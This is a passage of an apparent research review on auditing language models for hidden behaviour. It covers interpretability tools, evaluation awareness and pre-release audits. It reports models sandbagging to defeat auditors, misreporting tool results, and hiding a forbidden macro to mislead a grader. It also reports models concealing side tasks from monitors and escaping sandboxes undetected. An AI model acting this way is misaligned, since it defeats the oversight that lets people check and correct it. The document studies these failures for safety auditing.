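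An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour could use the method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Donoway et al., 2026), which trains between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on that behaviour. A model that already has the hidden tendency then shows it more readily than one that doesn't, and this distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. The difference disappeared when Donoway et al. trained too many parameters, presumably because any model can learn the behaviour with enough training.

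### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments use different definitions of success. An AuditBench audit succeeds if the agent names the behaviour, and varied prompting is a good way to elicit it. In the NLA game, the agent has to explain why the behaviours occur, and the NLA helped with this but did not help the agent find more behaviours. An NLA may well be the better tool for explaining a flaw, even if prompt generators are the best tool for finding it.

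What the models hide also differs between experiments. A model can reveal a secret word or a memorised description in a single sentence, which suits prefilling and text completion. A sandbagging model only gives wrong answers that look ordinary, and the auditor has to work out whether it could have done better. More prompts did not settle that question, but training the model on one example often helped.

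Audit results can also depend on whether the models were designed to evade detection. The three sabotage models that a human auditor caught in Anthropic's earlier test had not been trained to avoid detection, but the institute's red team designed both its sandbagging models and its decoys to defeat the auditors. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* reports that adversarial instructions have led both black-box and white-box methods to produce confident, incorrect guesses.

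The auditors differed greatly in ability and resources. A team of researchers with 160 hours can follow up an ambiguous SAE feature, which a small language model with one guess cannot do. Because white-box tools often return output that needs interpretation, experiments with weak auditors probably underestimate these tools. Auditors also had different access to other evidence. In one version of Anthropic's game, they could search the training data and didn't need the NLA. Auditors with an earlier copy of the model could see hidden changes in its token scores.

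Planting a behaviour may also make white-box tools look better than they are. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text, so simple tools can identify the subject. Mixing in unrelated training data weakens this signal, and Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their models on at least ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related data. Black-box methods can also benefit from artificial training, since a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own flaw is unusually likely to reproduce one. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training might leave neither kind of trace, so methods that succeed on planted flaws may fail to find it.

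## Experiments on behaviour that nobody planted

Most auditors care about a tool's success on planted flaws only if it carries over to flaws that nobody planted. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether it does, using CHIVE, the automated procedure that traced Gemma's mistake about the function randomNum to the function's parameter names. No tool that reads activations helped. The four researchers, three of whom had also helped develop NLAs, describe this result as surprising.

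### Finding odd behaviour and its causes

CHIVE starts with 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations in WildChat. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags any unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. An agent then edits the prompt in various ways, collects 30 new answers to each version, and compares how often the behaviour appears.

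For randomNum, neutral parameter names had almost eliminated the error, and further edits narrowed down the cause:

| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters get neutral names, "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" gets a neutral name | 17% |
| Only "min" gets a neutral name | 7% |
| The names become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |
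| The function appears without the rest of the program | 93% |

Most of the errors therefore occurred only when both names were present. The surrounding program did not contribute to them, and explicitly explaining the arithmetic barely reduced them.

Editing the prompt can also reveal errors in a model's explanation of its own behaviour. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, all 30 times, and cited the show's popularity in its written reasoning. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it only 4 times in 30.

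### Whether the tools helped

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. Each question claimed that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out edits with effects in between. The false claims were plausible, since each was a hypothesis that the investigating agent had thought worth testing. After filtering, the test had 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

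A predictor model read the transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one tool up to five times. Each NLA or SAE call covered up to 32 tokens, while each call to an activation oracle asked one question about a chosen stretch of text. The AUROC scores for the Gemma claims were:

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
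|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and the SAE considerably lowered Gemini's. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar, including when it wrote out its reasoning. More calls, more tokens per call, and a night of automated prompt tuning by Claude Fable 5 made no difference. On short transcripts, the researchers also gave the predictor the NLA's explanation of every token, but this did not help either.

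The explanations usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which a reader could already see in the transcript, but they almost never connected the two. Among 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, a judge model found the cause stated outright in the NLA text for only 3 (0.6%), or 1.2% when it read the explanations of every token. The researchers checked by hand only the statements the judge flagged, so the judge may have missed some. The AUROC scores do not depend on this judge.

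Vaguer clues were more common, appearing for 47% of the claims whose edit mattered and 30% of those whose edit did not. But adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed.

The NLA did change Opus's answers, sometimes for the better. In one conversation, Gemma wrongly explained the code "*&a5", a by-product of decompiling a program, as a trick to stop the compiler optimising it. Opus first thought the surrounding decompiled code had prompted the mistake. The NLA's explanations repeated the compiler idea without mentioning decompilation, and Opus correctly decided instead that Gemma had memorised the association.

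In another conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals and chose the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. This kind of error was typical. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. Opus seems to have treated the absence of a link in the explanations as evidence that no link existed.

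### What the negative result covers

The predictors could read activations but not change them or edit the prompt, because that would have meant running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This restriction rules out steering and other interventions, which are among the main uses of white-box access. The best achievable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

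A tester with ordinary access to the model could answer these particular questions without an NLA by running the edit. The test matters as a stand-in for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their cases were simpler than those in audits of new models. A model that writes code to fool a grader may plausibly have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing than one that misreads a parameter name, but nobody has tested this idea in this way.

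Audits also often make claims about what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour, but the two are harder to separate than they seem. If an NLA suggests that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them if it had thought this was illegitimate. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence".

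Defenders of NLAs often say the tools are for generating hypotheses, which auditors can then test by other means. To examine this, the researchers described four odd behaviours from the original NLA work, such as answering an English message in Russian, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. For every behaviour, the cause the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the result suggests that a good reader can often think of the right hypothesis without seeing any activations, and that the harder part is choosing between hypotheses.

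A further experiment tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its behaviour, and it became about as accurate as Opus reading the same transcripts. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen did equally well, so there was no sign that Qwen used any knowledge an outsider could not learn.

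### Information that a model has but does not report

NLAs did better at showing what a model had recognised. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify bloggers' age groups from their posts, the periods of old books from extracts, and English learners' native languages from their essays. They first removed any texts that gave away the answer. Qwen read either the document or only NLA explanations of its own activations at four to eight random points in the text. Across 32 wordings of the question, it was almost always more accurate with the explanations.

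Such traits help a model predict the next word, but developers have little reason to train a chatbot to name them. The result is good evidence that explanations can reveal information that a model has but does not use when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read the documents, so an auditor with a model that strong could have learned most of this from the text. The advantage of explanations may be larger when the audited model is among the strongest, because no better reader is available, but this experiment cannot show that.

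Bazzani and Mossing also looked for signs that a model knew it was making something up. They built 62 clerical tasks, such as finding a citation, that were impossible because a necessary tool was broken. They kept the tasks in which Qwen reliably invented the missing information without admitting it. The NLA explanations of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records". The judge wrongly flagged only about 1% of transcripts with no fabrication. Results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs, but an auditor would want leads like these phrases, especially because the false answers looked normal.

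An auditor could also apply an NLA to the monitoring model. *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* reports that explanations of a monitor's activations sometimes revealed an agent's cheating better than the monitor's direct verdict did, but that reading the monitor's chain of thought was even more useful.

### Whether a hint changed the answer

To study what caused Qwen's answers, Bazzani and Mossing gave it sets of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. They kept the cases in which Qwen chose the marked wrong option, then separated those in which it answered correctly without the square, meaning the square had influenced it, from those in which it gave the same wrong answer anyway. There were 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A judge then tried to tell the two kinds apart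 using the NLA's explanation of the last square. The judge's score rose during the first 100 training steps and then stopped improving, whatever the researchers changed about the NLA.

Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, found a similar limit in NLAs for two smaller open models. The models answered opinion-survey questions, with or without pressure such as a remark that most people had chosen option C. A classifier that counted words in the NLAs' explanations could identify the model's answer (AUROC of at least 0.98) and the direction of the pressure (at least 0.81). It scored only about 0.58 to 0.60 at identifying whether the pressure had changed the answer, no better than a classifier that saw just the answer.

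A linear probe on the same activations scored 0.68 for one kind of pressure and 0.86 for another, so the activations contained relevant information that the explanations left out. The probe may have detected something indirect, such as how unsure the model was. Sood then added a sentence to each explanation stating whether the pressure had worked. True sentences helped the reconstructor no more than false ones, which suggests that training does not reward the verbalizer for including this information. On a different set of questions, the explanations scored much higher, at 0.83 to 0.92, but that set had only 32 distinct claims, and their similar wording probably made the task easier.

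Sood's work also casts some doubt on experiments that use a language model to read NLA text. When Sood planted a unique word in every explanation from a swayed answer, a judge model comparing pairs of explanations picked the right one only 43% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other. A judge that finds nothing useful in the explanations may therefore have missed something.

Researchers who can change activations can directly test what causes a behaviour. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, asked two open models whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong. In some prompts, the user suggested that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the researchers found an explicit mention of it in only 113 of 500 responses.

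They then ran the model on one fixed response twice, with and without the suggestion in the prompt, and copied activations at selected tokens from one run into the other. They measured how far this moved the model's next-word probabilities towards those of the other run:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{difference after copying}}{\text{difference before copying}}$$

Copying the activations at the question, punctuation and line breaks recovered 19.3% of the difference in the DeepSeek model, and copying those at the question and whitespace recovered 16.2% in a Gemma model. Copying the same number of random tokens recovered much less. These activations therefore carried some of the suggestion's influence, though most of it evidently did not depend on them. An auditor choosing a few tokens to read with an NLA would probably skip the punctuation.

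Im and colleagues also trained small networks to turn activations from one run into those of the other. In the DeepSeek model, a network trained to match activations recovered 20.4% of the difference in output probabilities, while a network trained to match the output recovered 47.8%. This result is a reason to be cautious about tools trained to rebuild activations, such as NLAs, because the details that matter most for behaviour may contribute little to a reconstruction score.

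### Arithmetic without written working

Calculation is a harder test because a model can do several steps in its activations before it writes an answer. Researchers gave three open models about 900 competition problems for school pupils and required an immediate answer. They then used each model's public NLA to read the activation just before the answer.

Gemma-3-27B answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. The NLA's explanations at least hinted at a plausible method before 76% of these correct answers, but looked anything like a chain of reasoning before only 16%. Before wrong answers, only 14% of explanations hinted at a plausible method. Results for Llama-3.3-70B were similar, and the NLA for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B was much less informative. Across all the problems, the explanations gave a reasonably convincing account of Gemma's mistake for only 2 of its 763 wrong answers.

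One of the two concerned the smallest whole number $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma wrote 561. The explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes. The smallest is 561. When the researchers edited this mistake out of the explanation and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered 6.

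However, the NLA may only have inferred a likely explanation from the problem and the wrong answer, both of which it could partly recover from the activation. Claude Opus 4.7 guessed the same mistake from those two alone. Steering with a vector made for a different problem also corrected Gemma 17% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented explanations from the problem statements alone, and the best of ten rebuilt the activation as well as the NLA's own explanation did.

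The NLAs were also too imprecise to capture small numerical changes. When the researchers varied the price in a problem about soup cans, the reconstructions from all three NLAs were less accurate than simply using the average activation across the versions. Activation oracles have similar trouble predicting a model's answers. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle reading the tokens just before a model answered A or B predicted the choice barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55.

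### Reading more layers and more tokens

Some of these failures might come from giving the NLA a single activation from a single layer. Bazzani and Mossing's version takes activations from 28 layers but still has to reconstruct only layer 24. It was better than the standard NLA at detecting secrets and inserted concepts that are easier to read in early layers, and did about as well or better on the other tests. Adding a learned summary of all earlier tokens improved its estimates of when a book was written but had little effect on other tests.

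Another version addresses the cost of long transcripts by averaging the activations of $w$ neighbouring tokens and describing the average:

$$\bar h^{(w)}(t) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\frac{h(t-i)}{\lVert h(t-i)\rVert}$$

Here $h(t)$ is the activation at token $t$, and the division gives every token equal weight. With $w = 64$, an auditor needs about one explanation for every 64 tokens, but a signal at only one of those tokens makes up 1/64 of the average. This dilution made planted secret words harder to detect, because they show up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. Every token in an invented passage carried the signal, so fabrications became easier to detect as the window grew, until it extended beyond the passage. Training the NLA on averaged activations reduced the drop in detection of secret words.

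The researchers also gave the NLA 12 consecutive activations separately. Its explanations contained an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens copied from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Copied text gives an auditor no new information, though the NLA's test scores had not yet fallen much.

More training does not reliably help. Detection of secret words and inserted concepts improved for most of the training, but explanations of mathematical methods and book periods got worse. For the hint test, Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint. Sood's probe results suggest that activations contain some of this information, at least in other models and under other kinds of pressure.

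### What a model represents and what causes its behaviour

The results make sense if NLAs are better at showing what a model represents than at showing what causes its behaviour. An activation can encode a writer's native language, for example. But the effect of a hint depends on how the model would have answered without it, and there is no obvious reason for an activation to encode that. A model can also represent something that has no effect on its answer.

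Šekrst and Geld point out that the experiments supporting the NLA measure of evaluation awareness show that some internal state differs between tests and real use. That state could be a belief about being tested, or just a response to prompts that look artificial. Even if it is a belief, a further experiment would be needed to show that it changed the model's behaviour.

A rival explanation is that planted flaws are unusually easy to read because narrow training leaves traces in activations. An auditor can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word. In the randomNum case there was no such concept to find, because the names that caused the error were in the prompt.

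Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this explanation by planting the same quirks in different ways. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirk with activation oracles, steering and two versions of the logit lens, mostly using prompts unrelated to it.

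How easily the tools found a quirk depended strongly on how the researchers had planted it. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers included the training examples in the model's original preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, than when they trained the model on those examples afterwards. The first method is closer to how a commercial model would pick up an unintended habit. Quirks were generally much harder to find in new models that had learned them by imitating the answers of an already trained model.

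The rival explanation is therefore at least partly right, and success rates from auditing games such as AuditBench may overstate how well these tools work on flaws that arise by accident. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion parameters and did not test NLAs, so the size of the effect for NLAs is unknown. The fact that planted behaviour is easier to read also doesn't explain every result. Qwen3-8B's NLA revealed the writers' traits although nobody had planted them. The NLAs in Sood's survey experiment, also on ordinary models, gave little indication of whether pressure had changed an answer. If an explanation indicates that a model suspected a test, the auditor has a useful lead, but has to change the prompt or the activations to find out whether the suspicion affected the model's behaviour.

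## Audits of production models before release

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its auditors mainly examined the model's behaviour. They ran about 2,400 automated investigations, in which one model tests another in invented scenarios, and reviewed early use inside and outside the company. They also used activations to investigate behaviour they could not explain, and Anthropic has described three of these cases in enough detail to show what each method contributed.

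Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 calls the tool that described activations an activation oracle, but the tool wrote 256 tokens of free description for each activation instead of answering auditors' questions. It was apparently an early NLA, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later presented the same investigations as NLA case studies.

### Replies in Russian to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Reading the outputs was enough to detect this but not to explain it. In one case, a distressed user who could not sleep wrote a prompt that began "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka", and the model answered in Russian.

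The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka", the most obvious cue, with "champagne". This test needed no access to activations. At the word "next", which came before "vodka", the NLA's description included the claim that "the text opens with Russian", and an SAE feature for Russia became active. At "sitting", the description mentioned broken English, probably translated from Russian.

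The researchers then examined five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Because the model guessed the language so early and persistently, from so little evidence, the researchers suspected faulty training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, the model would have learned to look for traces of a foreign speaker and answer in that speaker's language. They later found training examples of this kind.

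The description at "next" was literally false, because the text opens in English, but its theme was right and led the researchers to the cause. A tester without access to the activations might have thought of the same cause, as two older Claude models often did in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment. Confirming the cause required the training data, which only Anthropic had.

### A tool result of 492 reported as 491

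The automated investigations also showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's result when the result was wrong or surprising. In one case, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

The answer was correct, but the model had misrepresented where it came from. SAE features for deception were active in its activations, which at first made this seem worse. An attribution graph, which traces how features influence an output, suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, the tool's result pushed it towards 492, but its own earlier calculation pushed it more strongly towards 491.

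The NLA's explanations also indicated that the model had calculated 491 in advance. They mentioned deception only once the model reached the misreported number. The researchers concluded that the model had not planned to deceive the user, but that it registered the discrepancy as it gave the wrong report. A black-box method also supported the conclusion that the model registered the discrepancy. When the auditors had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

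It is unclear how much the NLA contributed to the explanation. In February, Anthropic credited the attribution graph with revealing the innocent cause and used the NLA's descriptions mainly to examine what happened afterwards. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described using the NLA to form the hypothesis and the graph to check it. The agreement between the two methods is useful either way. But the lack of earlier references to deception in the NLA explanations is weak evidence that the model had no plan to deceive, because these explanations leave a lot out. A simple behavioural test could add evidence by giving the model problems too hard for it to solve without written working. If it was relying on its own calculation in the original case, it should report the tool's number on these problems.

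### Answer thrashing

While reviewing transcripts from training, Anthropic's researchers found that Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out one answer and then wrote another. In one transcript, it repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 cm² and then wrote 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and later attributed the error to a demon. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing, and did not see any in ordinary pilot use.

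The researchers suspected the cause before they used the NLA. Training rewards a model for matching a stored answer, and the stored answers to some problems, including the triangle problem, were wrong. Training had therefore rewarded the model for writing 48.

The NLA's description of a token in the problem statement, before the model had done any working, included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". An attribution graph traced the model's "48" to a feature that was active at the same stage and promoted that number. Both findings suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which then competed with its correct working. They supported the researchers' hypothesis, but the conflict was already visible in the transcript and largely explained by the wrong label.

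In this case and the Russian one, some of the best evidence came from the training data. Outside auditors rarely see training data, although Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes access to it.

### How often a model suspects a test

Two outside organisations tested early versions of Opus 4.6 and had trouble with evaluation awareness. AISI spent three working days checking whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and found no sabotage. It also compared the model with two earlier ones:

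| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated, unprompted | 2.3% | 11.0% | 11.4% |
| Picked the test out of two conversations, when asked | 80% | 72% | 62% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test, when asked | 45.5% | 12.5% | 15% |

Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests but mentioned them less often. Apollo Research, however, observed so many remarks about being tested that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

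Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for awareness that the model did not put into words. They collected transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of them about alignment and nine about capabilities, and processed each transcript as follows:

1. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls.
2. They generated an NLA explanation for each token.
3. A grader model judged whether each explanation referred to a test, and not merely to exam-like content.
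4. They counted the transcript as aware if the grader flagged any of the 50 explanations.

Measured awareness exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Measured awareness was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and some explanations named the benchmark.

As a control, the researchers applied the same procedure to 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The grader flagged two, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the explanations may have accurately described the subject without indicating that the model suspected it was being tested. The researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise floor. But with only 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scores 6% is not clearly above the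 noise.

### Why the percentage is only relative

Counting a transcript as aware when any one of 50 explanations is flagged turns small errors into large ones. If a fraction $q$ of explanations are wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, the share of transcripts wrongly counted as aware is

$$1-(1-q)^{50}$$

| Error rate per token | Transcripts wrongly counted as aware |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1% |
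| 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 3% | 78% |

An error rate of one in a thousand would therefore produce a score of about 5%. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them, but a sample of this size cannot show whether the error rate is as low as 0.1%. Ordinary conversations on Claude.ai provide better evidence. The procedure flagged under 1% of them, which implies an error rate of at most about 0.02% per token for that kind of text. Errors could be more common on exam questions, because the AV may recognise the format and mention a benchmark even if the model under study did not represent the question as a test.

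The score also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. In the destructive-coding test, they counted the model as aware in 16% of transcripts. Under the same independence assumption, sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would have raised this to about 29% for the same model.

The researchers tested the measure in two ways besides comparing evaluations with real use. First, they steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. Adding this vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. This worked even on multiple-choice tests where the model never mentioned being tested. The result shows that the measure responds to something related to testing, but an NLA would be expected to describe a concept that the researchers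 had just added to the activations.

Second, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise. This is a better check because it did not alter the activations directly. But the rewriting also removed the exam format, so the result does not rule out Šekrst and Geld's alternative explanation that the measure responds to artificial-looking prompts.

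The blackmail scenario shows how inaccurate the absolute figure can be. As described earlier, the model's written remarks showed awareness more often than the NLA did. Yet in February Anthropic, using the earlier version of the tool and a different grader, had reported "very high rates" of unspoken awareness in its blackmail scenario. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

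Asking a model whether it is being tested would take far fewer resources than using an NLA, but the answer would mean something different. AISI found that Opus 4.6 recognised a single conversation as a test far more often when asked than it mentioned being tested unprompted, and the question itself may have led it to look for clues. Asking is a good way to find out whether a model can recognise a test. The NLA measure is meant to find out whether the model had already done so while it was working, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim that it is the only way.

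### Whether the suspicion changes behaviour

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. To check whether it did for Opus 4.6, Anthropic subtracted vectors related to evaluation awareness from the model's activations and repeated its behavioural tests. Subtracting one of the vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful system prompts. The overall rate of misbehaviour was still lower than Sonnet 4.5's without steering. Rates of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes remained near zero.

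These results are reassuring, but steering did not completely remove the model's awareness that it was being tested. In the blackmail scenario, the model almost stopped remarking on the test, but NLA descriptions still indicated awareness fairly often. The experiment therefore does not show what Opus 4.6 would do if it had no suspicion.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports larger effects. Subtracting any of three such vectors increased misbehaviour, including deceiving users and leaving out important information. The model often identified a problem in its reasoning but ignored it in its answer. However, most of the control vectors, made from irrelevant pairs of sentences such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects in the same direction. Steering also made the model's writing worse. Some of the increase may therefore have come from general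 damage to the model. Anthropic tentatively concludes that evaluation awareness may make Opus 4.8 modestly more honest and thorough.

Anthropic also used the vectors as probes to measure how realistic its audits were. It compared its staff's real coding sessions with simulated sessions based on them. About 30% of the simulated sessions scored no higher for evaluation awareness than the median real session. This figure would be 50% if the two groups' scores had the same distribution. Other kinds of audit produced considerably higher evaluation-awareness scores. An outside tester could use a judge model to compare realism, as Kissane and colleagues did, but the probes measure a response inside the model being tested.

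### Reasoning about graders

A model that learns in training to satisfy an automated grader may neglect what the user asked for. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in the spring of 2026, did this when it used a macro in a training task that prohibited them and added a variable to its code stating that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, NLA explanations described this variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

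A person who compared the code with the instructions could have found both the macro and the false statement. The NLA added a possible motive, which the researchers did not independently confirm for this transcript. In their related experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers because a prompt rewarded them. That experiment shows that an NLA can reveal a reward's influence on a model's answers even when the model does not mention it, but it involved a different model and an artificial task.

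For Opus 4.8, Anthropic looked for such reasoning on a larger scale. It sampled tens of thousands of episodes from training, applied an NLA to 50 random tokens in each, and had a Claude-based classifier look for references to graders. In about 5% of episodes, the classifier found such references even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. A second classifier judged that the model was trying to exploit the grader in 0.5% of all episodes. That figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, many of which may have been harmless.

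If one flagged explanation was enough for an episode to count, a 0.1% error rate per token could account for the entire 5%. Anthropic says other early experiments give it some confidence that the NLA was not simply inventing these references, but it does not trust the procedure to give precise rates. The true rate could also be higher, because the procedure covers only a small part of each episode. The findings are more useful as a reason to examine particular transcripts than as an estimate of how often the model thinks about graders.

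Black-box monitoring also detected part of the problem, because Opus 4.8 sometimes discussed graders in its written reasoning. Anthropic considers the trend worth watching, although its effects on behaviour appeared modest.

Anthropic used SAEs, which take less compute to run, to monitor training more broadly. It chose features related to cheating, deception, distress and other concerns, and flagged transcripts in which a feature was unusually active. This turned up more answer thrashing, as well as solutions that fitted a narrow test case instead of the task. Anthropic sometimes fixed the training problems it found this way, but never used the features as a training signal.

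Anthropic also gave an AI investigator SAE features and other interpretability tools to study transcripts already flagged for bad behaviour. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.8 to describe an image that was not there, and the model made up a description. Its written reasoning never acknowledged that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" feature was active. A tester who knew there was no image could see that the description was false. The feature suggested that the model had also registered the missing image, which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

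### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final answers. Several recent results suggest that this reasoning is becoming less informative, which would deprive black-box auditors of one of their best sources of evidence.

Models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on mathematics problems, described earlier, showed a large increase in this ability over previous models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a similar improvement in Claude Mythos 5.2, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In November, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason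 without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. That would make the trend hard to avoid, because better pretraining is one of the main ways developers make models more capable.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In earlier tests, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this, and that longer reasoning and more training after pretraining made them worse. OpenAI considered this good news for monitoring. But according to 凤凰网, AISI's newer results show that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out in this way in ordinary use.

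Opus 4.6 showed a related change in a test where Anthropic instructed models to complete a harmful side task along with their main task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. The side task came up in Opus 4.5's reasoning 74% of the time, but in Opus 4.6's only 26% of the time. Even so, Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in only 18% of runs.

A monitor that has access only to a model's actions has become less reliable. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can do. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes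 that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these changes came faster than AISI had expected. Most of this evidence concerns what models can do when instructed, and does not show that they hide their reasoning without being told to.

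The reasoning that models do write still appears to carry its ordinary meaning. To check for hidden codes in Opus 4.6's reasoning, Anthropic trained two copies of its base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, one with the original reasoning and one with a paraphrase. If the original wording had carried hidden information, the second copy should have done worse, but the two performed about equally well. A similar test of Opus 4.8 gave the same result. At least in mathematics, the main problem therefore seems to be information missing from the written reasoning rather than encoded in it.

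Developers may be able to restore some of a model's lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes training that encourages a model's reasoning to retain as much information as possible about its eventual output. This substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. In ordinary models, it made safety-related behaviour easier to predict from both the reasoning and activation probes, so developers could use it to help both kinds of auditor.

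The decline makes white-box methods more necessary, but the NLAs for open models often failed to describe how a model had solved a mathematics problem without written working. This is the kind of reasoning that is disappearing from the text. NLAs for the newest models may do better, but a developer would have to test this before relying on them to recover this reasoning.

### Changes in research priorities

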